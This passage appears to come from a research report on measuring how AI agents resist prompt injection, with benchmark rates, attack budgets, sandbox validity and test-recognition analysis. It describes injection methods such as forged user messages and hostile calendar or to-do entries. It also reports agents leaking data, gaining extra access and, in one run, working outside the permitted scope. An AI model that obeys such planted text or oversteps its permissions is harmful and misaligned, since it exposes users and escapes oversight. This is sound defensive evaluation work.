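x = (attack type, moment, place, budget, permissions)

where permissions are the actions the agent can take without asking anyone. For a given agent and set of tasks, let h(x) be the share of episodes in which the agent performs a harmful action, and f(x) the share in which it fails its user's task. The tester states a tolerable rate for each, α and β. Then

safe region = {x : h(x) ≤ α}

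robust region = {x : f(x) ≤ β}

The safety and robustness boundaries are the edges of the safe and robust regions. Someone has to choose α and β before either boundary is defined. If a company expects its agents to read 1,000 poisoned invitations a year and can accept one leak, α is 0.1%. For an attack that only adds a junk appointment, an α of 5% might be fine.

Choosing β is harder because agents fail some tasks even without an attack. GPT-4.1 misses 21.4% of its users' goals in ToolHazard when it isn't attacked, so any β below 21.4% already puts it outside the robust region. A tester who wants to isolate the attacker's effect can instead limit the additional failures under attack, f(x) − f(clean).

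### Where the two boundaries come apart

Mou and colleagues tried six ways of wrapping the attacker's instruction on ToolHazard's 87 long tasks. The table shows two of their seven models and uses their names for the attacks. Utility is the rate at which the agent achieved its user's goals. Both utility and attack success include partial credit.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 utility | GPT-4.1 attack success | Gemini 3.1 Pro utility | Gemini 3.1 Pro attack success |
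|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Basic combined | 75.9% | 1.2% | 81.9% | 3.5% |
| Important template | 74.7% | 70.6% | 80.7% | 23.1% |
| Multi-turn | 41.3% | 58.0% | 82.7% | 24.2% |
| Decision hijacking | 52.5% | 50.1% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| Reasoning criteria | 78.1% | 30.4% | 81.7% | 63.2% |
| Tool selection | 74.1% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 32.6% |

Suppose a tester sets the safety boundary at 40% attack success and the robustness boundary at a 10-point loss of utility. No real deployment should accept 40%, but that threshold helps separate the results in this table. The multi-turn and decision-hijacking attacks push GPT-4.1 over both boundaries. The important-template and tool-selection attacks push it far over the safety boundary but reduce its utility by less than five points. Gemini 3.1 Pro never crosses the robustness boundary, and it crosses the safety boundary only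 under the reasoning-criteria attack.

The last case, in which the attack succeeds and the agent still finishes the user's task, is more worrying for users because they would notice almost nothing if they judged the agent by its finished work. Gemini did what the attacker wanted 63.2% of the time and still achieved 81.7% of its users' goals. If every goal were either fully achieved or failed, at least 44.9% of the episodes would have to contain both a finished task and a successful attack (63.2 + 81.7 − 100).

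GPT-4.1's collapse under the multi-turn attack looks different. Because the payload is disguised as part of the conversation, the model may have treated the attacker's request as the current one and dropped the user's. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

No attack in the table leaves an agent safe but unable to do its job. That can happen, for instance, if a planted warning causes an agent to stop legitimate work.

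#### The average attack and the worst one

A single summary figure for each model depends on how the tester combines the attacks. The averages below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Average attack success | Success of the worst attack | Utility under that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.7% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 65.9% | 64.2% |
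| GPT-5 | 39.2% | 59.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 54.3% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 63.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.8% | 43.2% | 38.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores better than GPT-5 on average but worse on the worst attack. The worst-attack score better indicates how a model would fare against a determined attacker, who will use whatever works. The average is more relevant to an attacker who picks a method blindly, though even then giving all six methods equal weight is arbitrary.

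Qwen3-4B has the lowest rates on both measures, which Mou and colleagues attribute to its weak ability to follow instructions. It also achieves fewer than half of its users' goals, so its low rates are not a reason to prefer it.

With α at 1%, none of the 42 combinations of model and attack falls inside the safe region. The lowest rate is 1.18%, which matches one success in 85 cases. The true rate could still be above or below 1%, since the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 6.4%. Finding a boundary at such a strict limit takes far more episodes than this benchmark has tasks.

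#### Moving the boundaries by training

Mou and colleagues also trained two small models on other simulated environments. They first showed each model successful runs without attacks, then used reinforcement learning in attacked environments with the reward

R = R_task − R_injected

where the first term measures progress on the user's task and the second progress on the attacker's. An agent that does nothing earns zero, so refusing to work is never the best policy.

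For Qwen3-8B, average attack success fell from 36.1% to 18.1% and utility rose from 67.6% to 75.9%. Attack success also fell on AgentDojo, from 29.2% to 18.3%.

For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the examples of successful work raised utility from 38.2% to 67.3%, but they also raised the attack success rate from 25.1% to 29.9%. A more competent agent can also be better at carrying out the attacker's task. The full training lowered attack success to 22.8% and raised utility to 70.7%. Overall, almost all of the gain was in robustness, so a tester who looked only at attack success would have thought the training barely worked.

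### Searching for the edge

Testing every combination of conditions usually takes too many episodes. Six attack types, four places to inject them, three moments, four budgets and two levels of permission make 576 combinations, or 57,600 episodes at 100 per combination. A tester can instead start from one baseline and change one condition at a time, so that any change in the result has one likely cause. This takes 15 combinations and 1,500 episodes.

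OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison for permissions, but without an attacker. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated access rights, both with and without a confirmation policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. It then counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data.

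| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

If the tolerable rate is 10%, the policy moves GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the safe region to inside it. At 5%, Sol is outside the region and Astra is inside it, with or without the policy. The policy's effect also depends on the kind of harm. It cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but its rate of data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%.

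Changing one condition at a time misses harm that occurs only when two conditions change together. In the to-do list attack described earlier, one item tells the agent to make the attacker the user's emergency contact, and another tells it to send that contact a deposit. A tester who tried each item alone would find that neither sends money to the attacker, and would draw the boundary in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues found agents particularly vulnerable to such combinations. It makes sense to reserve some test runs for pairs of conditions that an attacker could plausibly combine.

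Once a tester knows roughly where the rate changes, the remaining episodes should go there. Suppose the limit α is 10% and attacks succeed in 3% of cases with four tries and 18% with 16. The next test should use eight tries, and the one after that should halve whichever gap contains the crossing. This saves many episodes because conditions far from the limit take few to classify. About 15 episodes are usually enough to show that a true rate of 40% exceeds 10%, but showing the same for a true rate of 12% takes nearly 2,000. In practice, a boundary is therefore a band of conditions that the tester can't classify with the episodes available, and the report should give the band's width.

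Binary search works for the number of tries because extra tries can only add successes. It doesn't work for places or attack types, which have no natural order. It is risky for timing because the experiment on reading order found no steady rise or fall.

### Plotting success against budget

Of all the conditions, the attack budget is the easiest to leave out of a headline and one of the most important. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

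1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. An agent that resists 98% of attacks therefore gives way to most attackers who can try 100 times. Solving for k gives the position of the safety boundary along this one dimension:

k = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p)

For α = 10% and p = 2%, k is 5.2, so the agent is inside the boundary at five tries (9.6%) and outside it at six (11.4%).

The formula describes real attacks poorly. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, and *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) identifies them as results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made success practically certain.

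#### Why tries are not independent

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed on 20% of tries in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average is still 2% per try. But after 100 tries per scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only 10% of scenarios, compared with 87% if every scenario had the same 2% rate. The attacker succeeds early in the easy scenarios, and the curve then goes flat.

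Attempts also resemble each other. Rewording one trick 20 times is closer to making one attempt than 20. If an attacker produces every attempt in the same way, the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and a tester who measured only single attempts shouldn't use it to predict the result of 200.

An attacker who learns from earlier tries can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later tries are better. On InjecAgent, for example, IterInject's revised attacks succeeded about 30 times as often as the original wording. In real use, an attacker may succeed less often than predicted if a failed attack alerts the user or a filter and the attacker gets no more tries.

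The only reliable way to get the curve is to measure it. For each scenario, the tester records how many tries the first successful attack took, up to the budget, then plots the share of scenarios broken within each number of tries. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, which are direct attempts by a user to get forbidden help, and counts the model as successful at a budget of n only if it resists all n attacks.

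A flat stretch in such a curve is evidence that the agent is robust if the attacker was still varying its methods. If the attacker had stopped trying new methods, as the trained attackers in the PIPETTE study did, the flat stretch reflects the attacker's limits rather than the agent's.

Safeguards lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, and the safeguards may have stopped attacks in three of them. In that case, the 95% confidence intervals for the two percentages would overlap widely.

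### Adaptive stress testing

Aviation engineers faced a similar search problem with ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It fails so rarely in simulation that engineers could run a huge number of random encounters and learn little about its failures. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues published adaptive stress testing, a method for finding these failures.

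The method hands control of the simulation's chance events to a search program. At each step the program chooses a disturbance dₜ, such as a turn by the other aircraft, a slow response by the pilot or an error in a sensor. It looks for the sequence that maximises

log P(d₁) + log P(d₂) + … + log P(d_T)

among sequences that end in a near collision. P is the probability of the disturbance in ordinary flight, so the sum favours failures that could plausibly happen. A near collision caused by a single one-in-ten event scores −2.3, while one that needs two separate one-in-a-hundred events scores −9.2. The program would report the first.

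Most sequences end safely, and a result of "no failure" alone would not help the program decide where to search next. The program therefore also receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so it searches for encounters similar to the near misses rather than the wide ones.

The searches for injection attacks have much the same structure. Jin and colleagues' four-level grade replaces the miss distance, because a payload that the agent partly followed is closer to success than one it ignored. Their scores for how well a payload fits the page partly replace P by steering the search away from attacks that no one would encounter.

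Unlike aircraft testing, injection searches find damaging failures without showing which are likely. Engineers can estimate from recorded flights how often aircraft turn suddenly, but they have no such record of what strangers will write in calendar invitations. An attacker also chooses unusual text precisely because it works. How well a payload fits its page doesn't indicate how often such payloads occur.

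Adaptive stress testing might be better suited to the non-adversarial part of an episode. This part includes chance events whose frequency a tester can measure, such as how crowded the user's calendar is, which route the agent takes and whether a tool times out. With the payload fixed, a search over these events could find the most likely combination in which the assistant leaks mail.

Neither kind of search gives h(x) directly. If an attacker program finds a failure in every scenario, the tester knows that failures exist but still has to sample new episodes at the stated conditions to learn how common they are.

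### Current rates by agent framework

Chen and colleagues' DecodingTrust-Agent Platform offers the widest comparison of complete agents. Its benchmark, from May 2026, includes 3,876 attack tasks, some with hostile users and some with hidden instructions.

Google's ADK with Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable to hostile users, whose attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time. Claude Code was the most resistant agent overall, but more than 25% of attacks on it still succeeded.

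An agent's resistance to hostile users is a poor predictor of its resistance to hidden instructions. Hostile users succeeded more often than hidden instructions against Claude Code, OpenClaw and the agents in OpenAI's kit. Gemini-based agents did relatively well against hostile users. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Gemini following instructions less readily, but that explanation fits poorly with how often hidden instructions succeeded against it.

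Agents were more likely to leak data or misuse access rights than to produce sexual content or help with weapons. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training covers the latter harms better. A request for help with a weapon is recognisable from its wording, but sending an email attachment is a leak only if the recipient shouldn't have it, so the agent has to keep track of who may see what over several steps.

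The 55.7% rate for Google's ADK includes attacks through skills and tool descriptions, which most outsiders could not carry out. The rate was 26.7% for attacks through the environment alone.

Chen and colleagues also developed each attack against a stand-in agent, then used it unchanged on every agent in the comparison. This makes the comparison repeatable, but an attacker who could revise the attack against each agent would probably do better. The comparison could also favour agents that differ most from the stand-in.

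### Current rates by model

The companies' own figures are mostly much lower. The newest figures in this report are for models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan selected 1,810 injection attacks from competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

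If attempts are independent, these figures correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The true per-attempt averages are probably higher, because some scenarios are easier than others.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of those indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed in October with 97.13% and 95.80%, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Although both Astra and Luna resisted more than 95% of the injections, Luna failed about 20 times as often (4.20% against 0.21%).

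A third OpenAI test is closer to a planted injection in a working environment. The agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, so their exposure was nearly equal. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% rate is not an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

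A newer version of a model isn't always more resistant to attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but the decline is reason enough not to assume that GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% also holds for its successor.

#### Anthropic

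Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an attack success rate in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, with an adaptive attacker that had 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is probably a share of individual attempts, because getting that figure as a share of scenarios would require at least 241 scenarios. If so, the attacker could eventually have succeeded in anywhere from under 1% to more than half of the scenarios, depending on how the successes were spread.

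Gray Swan has also tested Claude models on a benchmark it runs with AISI. Across the benchmark's 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online summary *Prompt Injection Robustness*. Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero even at 100 attempts. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the low single-attempt rate, because a few vulnerable scenarios would probably have raised the rate over that many attempts. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

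#### Google

The Gemini results above come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and Google has since released Gemini 4. For one version, Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists headline rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks. The misuse rates measure how often a hostile user gets past the safeguards in one attempt, and the cheating rate is measured without an attacker. None of these rates measures how Gemini 4 responds to a poisoned email.

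### Why these figures do not make a ranking

The simplest demonstration is that one model can have very different rates.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's attacks | average per query | 0.21% |
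| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

Vachhani gives the 0% for coding, which comes from the same system card as the other two Opus figures. It is unsound to compare Astra's 8.5% with either Opus 4.6's coding result, which would make Opus look safer, or its computer-use result, which would make Opus look less safe.

For Astra, part of the gap exists because one test counts single queries and the other counts 15 attempts. The attackers also differ. OpenAI trained Astra to resist injections with the same GPT-Red approach that it used in the internal test, so those attacks were probably closer to Astra's training than the ones people wrote for Gray Swan's competitions. The competition participants also wrote their attacks months before Astra's release and couldn't adapt them to it.

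ToolHazard's rates include partial successes, unlike those of Chen and colleagues. The tests also differ in how often the agent reads the payload. Chen and colleagues' rates for Claude Code reflect its software as well as the Claude model.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same 1,810 attacks with the same number of attempts, and their attack success rates of 8.5% and 27.0%, respectively, are good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better. To compare models from different companies, a tester would have to run them all on the same tasks, with the same permissions and attack budget, and publish the whole curve for each.

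## Whether sandbox results hold for deployed agents

Even if every company tested its models on the same tasks against the same attacker, the results would describe how agents behave in a sandbox rather than in a customer's real mailbox. The sandbox is a copy, the tester knows more than most attackers do, the agent may recognise the test, and the developer may have trained the model on it. These problems cast more doubt on a result when the agent resists an attack than when it falls for one. A payload that works in a reasonably faithful sandbox reveals a weakness that someone could exploit, but if it fails, a real attacker can still try others.

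### The environment is a copy

Mou and colleagues acknowledge this limit for ToolHazard. Their environments may lack the quirks of companies' private software, interactions specific to one deployment, and rare failures. They describe the benchmark as a reproducible stress test and say it does not directly estimate production risk.

The evidence that ToolHazard's environments are realistic is also indirect. They average 18.3 tools each, close to AgentDojo's 18.5, but AgentDojo is a simulation too. Three students inspected and approved all 28 test environments, but they were comparing each program with the plan a language model had written for it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) calls this kind of check verification, which is separate from validation, or checking whether the plan resembles the real system.

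Judging by their names, well over half of the 28 environments concern health or fitness, such as hospital billing and sleep tracking, so results averaged across them are a poor guide to how an agent would behave in a bank.

#### A limit set by the weakest evidence

Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu Research propose a rule for how far a sandbox result can support a claim about deployment. They developed it for robots, vehicles and industrial control as well as software agents, and report no new experiments.

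A reviewer first writes down the deployment claim, D. The reviewer then picks out the kinds of evidence that D cannot do without, from a list of fifteen that includes reproducibility, containment, realistic attacks and evidence of transfer to the real setting. Each gets a grade of Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. The support for the claim can be no better than the lowest grade:

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D)

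Here Rel(D) is the set of necessary kinds of evidence and e(d) is the grade of each.

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1% of strangers' attacks will make its mailbox assistant leak private mail. Its sandbox logs every message and resets exactly, so observability and reproducibility are Strong. All the attacks use one template, so attack realism is Weak. Nobody has compared the sandbox with real accounts, so transfer is Absent, which means support for the claim is also Absent. Running ten times as many episodes would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't change the grade for support. A good comparison with real accounts would raise the highest grade the claim's support could get to Weak, and the next step would be to improve the attacks.

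*AI Sandboxes* gives the example of an agent that completes many tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two collections of simulated applications. Complete records and fixed software versions can earn these tests a grade of Strong for observability and reproducibility. But the tests provide no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent on a real account, so Singh and colleagues grade the support for safe use of real accounts as Absent. The tests can still support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these sandboxed tools.

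The rule does not estimate the probability of safety, and even Strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. A sandbox that lacks one necessary kind of evidence gets the same result as one that lacks them all. The outcome also depends on which kinds of evidence the reviewer considers necessary, so a company could improve its grade by leaving transfer off the list. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient, but someone still has to check that these requirements are followed.

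The rule is most useful for deciding what to measure next, which for injection tests is usually whether sandbox results transfer to deployed agents. Testers could borrow a method from robotics. SIMPLER, which the framework cites, runs the same robot controllers on paired real and simulated tasks and checks whether they rank in the same order in both. Agent testers could plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to add a junk appointment, in both a sandbox and a set of real test accounts. Red Hat's MiDojo would help with part of this, since it can test an agent where it is already running. If the agents ranked in the same order in both settings, the sandbox would be a sound basis for choosing between them, even if its rates were too high or too low.

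A developer can also add a control outside the model, such as software that holds every message to an unknown address until the user approves it. The safety claim then depends less on whether the model resists the payload. But the control needs its own tests, and it offers little protection if the same payload can fool it.

A security result applies only to the configuration tested. Zhu and Cai recommend reporting the versions of the model and harness, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and which parts of the system the test treats as trusted. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% attack success rate came from a test with safeguards on, so a customer who runs the model without them should not rely on that figure.

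### The tester knows more than the attacker

Unlike the attacker that Jin and colleagues imagine, MobileProbe has full control of the simulated phone and can run the target agent on the user's task and record everything the agent does.

Their reply is that the finished attack needs neither privilege. They describe the search as a function

(g, o, τ, M) → (δ, k, v)

The method takes the user's task, the attacker's objective, a recording of the agent's steps in a run without an attack, and a memory of earlier successful attacks. It returns a payload, the step at which the agent should encounter it, and its form, which is either planted text or a fake dialog box. The attacker then only has to put the static payload in place in that form.

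This shows that an outsider could deliver the attack, but not that an outsider could have devised it. The two privileges are less of a problem here than they seem, because anyone who can install a publicly available phone agent can practice attacks on their own simulated phone, with full control and as many trials as their resources allow.

A stranger would find it harder to learn the user's task. MobileProbe gives its payload-writing model the task and a summary of what the agent intends to do on the chosen page, and tells the model to connect the attacker's goal to them. As described earlier, Conartist succeeded much less often on changed tasks, which suggests that knowing the task helps an attacker.

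#### When the payload fits only one agent

A search can also overfit a payload to one agent, or even to a single run that succeeded by chance. Suppose every candidate payload works in 20% of runs. A search with 15 trials then has a 96% chance of finding at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁵), but the payload it selects still works in only 20% of later runs, which is the risk to a user who encounters it. Jin and colleagues average three evaluations per task, which corrects for this difference only if each evaluation replays the finished payload instead of repeating the search.

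The experiment described earlier, which used pages borrowed from another agent, tested only where the attack text was placed, so it doesn't show how often one agent would obey wording that MobileProbe had tuned on another.

*Evolution Under Fire* has more direct evidence on whether a payload's wording transfers. Its attack search produced 82 successful payloads on AgentDyn, each developed against one version of the harness. When the payloads were replayed on four other versions, 43 worked on all four, and 36 of those never disrupted the user's task. This is substantial transfer between versions, but every test used GPT-4o-mini, so the result does not show that a payload tuned on one model works on another.

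The attacker that Guo and colleagues trained against GPT-4o also succeeded against GPT-5.4. However, it wrote a new payload for each case, so its skill at writing attacks transferred without any single payload having to work on both models.

The static payload therefore works well for a developer who wants to find weaknesses, but it is not enough to estimate how often outside attackers would succeed. To estimate that, a tester could freeze the finished payloads and rerun them on the same agent, then on other agents, and then on other tasks that lead to the same page. The drop in success at each stage would show how much the attack had depended on the original run, agent and task.

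### The agent may recognise the test

An agent might resist a payload because it suspects someone is grading it, or obey because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how often agents recognise injection tests and how doing so changes their behaviour. The available evidence comes from other kinds of test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents recognise injection tests. Alignment evaluations examine whether a model misbehaves of its own accord, often in a scenario built to tempt it. An injection test can be an ordinary task with one hostile passage, which may provide fewer clues, although the passage could itself be a clue if it uses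 a well-known template.

Agents that recognise a test do not always become more careful. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the July incident described earlier, found that agents often said their task was artificial. Most often they inferred that the task was impossible and that the testers wanted to see whether they would make up an answer. In one run, GLM 5.2 decided that its capabilities were being tested, which led it to try inventive methods outside the permitted scope. The study does not attribute the behaviour it observed mainly to this recognition. It also notes that OpenAI's agents recognised a well-known public evaluation during the real incident.

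*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents take actions such as gaining extra access because these would help them reach a goal. In a scan of 1,680 runs, agents that showed clear signs of recognising the test mostly refused or finished the task safely, though the unwanted behaviour occurred in one such run. The clear cases came mainly from a Gemini Pro model in situations where the permitted route was blocked.

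#### Measuring recognition

The same scan shows why recognition is hard to count. It searched the agents' answers and readable reasoning for words such as "evaluator", "supervisor" and "simulation". Most matches were part of the task, such as a program the agent was using to check a report. The scan could not read encrypted reasoning, and this kind of search cannot detect suspicions that an agent never writes down.

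A language-model judge can avoid some of the false matches. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) instructs its judge not to treat describing or planning the task as evidence of evaluation awareness. The judge also records what kind of test the model suspects, and the study counts only suspicions of a safety test.

In injection tests, a judge would also have to distinguish whether the agent suspects an attack or suspects a test. If the mailbox assistant writes that a calendar invitation looks like a prompt injection and ignores it, the assistant is doing what its developer wants and could do the same for a real user. But if it ignores the invitation because, as it writes, the mailbox looks like a benchmark, it might obey the same text in a real mailbox.

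Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition could matter. If the agent recognises the test in a share q of episodes, the measured attack success rate is

h = q·h₁ + (1 − q)·h₀

where h₁ is the rate when it recognises the test and h₀ the rate when it doesn't. Suppose the measured rate is 3% and the agent never obeys once it recognises the test. If it recognises 40% of tests, h₀ is 5%. If it recognises 90%, h₀ is 30%. This is an extreme case, because an agent can notice a test and behave just as it would have anyway.

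One way to test whether agents resist attacks more often when they recognise a test is to run the same tasks and payloads in two versions of the sandbox. One version would keep telltale details such as placeholder names and nearly empty mailboxes, and the other would replace them with realistic ones. If the agent obeyed the payload more often in the realistic version, and read it equally often in both, results from the ordinary sandbox would understate the risk. Simply comparing episodes in which the agent did and did not recognise the test would be less informative, because crude payloads may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to resist.

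### Training on the test

An agent trained on a benchmark may learn that benchmark's patterns instead of general resistance to attacks. To guard against this, Mou and colleagues trained their two small models in 60 environments separate from the 28 in the ToolHazard benchmark, and also tested the models on AgentDojo. The attack success rates below include control models that went through both supervised and reinforcement learning, but in environments without attacks. These controls show how much of the change came from the attacks in the training.

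| Model and test | Before training | Trained without attacks | Trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ToolHazard | 36.10% | 19.27% | 18.06% |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 29.16% | 27.08% | 18.34% |
| Qwen3-4B, ToolHazard | 25.05% | 32.41% | 22.76% |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | 14.23% | 13.07% | 7.17% |

For Qwen3-8B, the benefit of including attacks in training differs between the two tests. On ToolHazard, training without attacks produced 93% of the improvement, so the attacks seem to have added very little. On AgentDojo, the attacks account for most of the improvement. This may be because the training and ToolHazard environments came from the same generator, so practice in one helped the model keep to its task in the other. AgentDojo's environments were built independently, which makes it the better test of general resistance.

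The AgentDojo result for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. Most of that model's percentages match fractions of 144, which suggests that Mou and colleagues used only part of the benchmark for it. With 144 cases, the gap between 27.08% and 18.34% is about 13 cases (p is about 0.09). The figures for Qwen3-4B match fractions of 949, and its fall from 13.07% to 7.17% is too large to put down to chance. The Qwen3-4B result is therefore stronger evidence that training with attacks helps in unfamiliar environments.

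The training and test environments may also be more alike than the separation implies, since both lists include one called EcommerceProductReviewSystem. These could be two different programs, but the shared name suggests at least a similar design.

#### Attacks that the model has not seen

Mou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on three of their six attack types and tested it on the other three. Attack success fell from 37.19% to 26.92%, close to the 25.45% they got by training on all six. They conclude that the model learned more than how to resist the particular attacks it was trained on.

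The control weakens this conclusion, because training without any attacks had already lowered the rate to 28.75%. The remaining 1.8 points amount to about five cases in 261. The new attacks also partly overlapped with the training set, because the tool-selection attack opens with the same forged user message as the important-template attack used in training. A stricter experiment would group attacks by technique and keep whole groups out of training. Changing the wording is not enough, since He and colleagues found that thousands of differently worded attacks can rely on a few techniques.

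#### Improving the software around the model

*Evolution Under Fire* leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the harness. GPT-5 studies the records of one version's successes and failures, then writes a new version. Later versions can build on the new one only if it keeps at least 80% of the original's successes on each measure of useful work. This prevents the search from making the agent safe by disabling it.

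With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, the selected harness cut successful attacks from 282 of 560 (50.4%) to 17 (3.0%). Under attack, the agent completed 219 of its users' tasks, up from 202. When users directly asked for the things that attackers wanted, it completed 25 of 28 requests, down from 28.

The 3.0% rate was measured on the same benchmark that guided the search. Picking the luckiest of many versions could lower the rate by a point or two, but not from 50.4% to 3.0%. The greater risk is that the harness is overfitted to AgentDyn's tasks and fixed attacks. The researchers checked the code for benchmark names and copied attack text, but this check can miss a rule that happens to work only on these tasks.

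The researchers then put the harness around another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further changes. Successful attacks fell from 180 of 560 (32.1%) to five (0.9%), so the harness does not depend on peculiarities of GPT-4o-mini. However, the tasks and attacks were the same ones used in the search. Running the harness on a different benchmark, with no further search, would test whether it also works on other tasks and attacks.

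The search also suggests that a fixed set of attacks stops being informative after a while. The researchers continued the search for 128 more versions with AgentDyn's attacks alone, and separately for 128 more with newly developed attacks added. The search with new attacks found four sufficiently useful versions that let through at most 32 of AgentDyn's 560 attacks, while the search without them found one.

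#### What held-out tests can show

A held-out test uses material that was excluded from training and from selection of the final version. The conclusions it supports depend on which part of the test is new.

| New in the final test | Explanation that a good result makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Attack techniques | The agent learned to spot particular attacks |
| Environments and tasks | The agent learned the habits of one set of applications |
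| The model inside the harness | The defence relies on one model's peculiarities |
| An attacker who adapts to the finished agent | The defence stops only attacks written before it existed |

Changing both the application and the format of the attack can reveal failures that neither change reveals alone. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's internal activity just before it replies. Adding closely matched harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced false alarms, even in new applications. But in those applications it also made the detectors miss more attacks, especially plain-text ones without the usual attack formatting. Testing only in familiar applications would have made this training look better than it was.

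Held-out test cases also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer sees a score and adjusts the agent, some information about the test gets into the design, even if the developer never reads the cases. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing private test cases regularly, having independent testers repeat the results, and publishing the difference between public and private scores. If an agent obeys 3% of the public attacks and 12% of equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the public set.

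All of these attacks still come from researchers or their software. Mou and colleagues leave tests with naturally occurring attacks to future work. Companies that run agents could run such tests by saving the hostile messages their filters catch and replaying them in a sandbox, although this would leave out attacks that nobody noticed.
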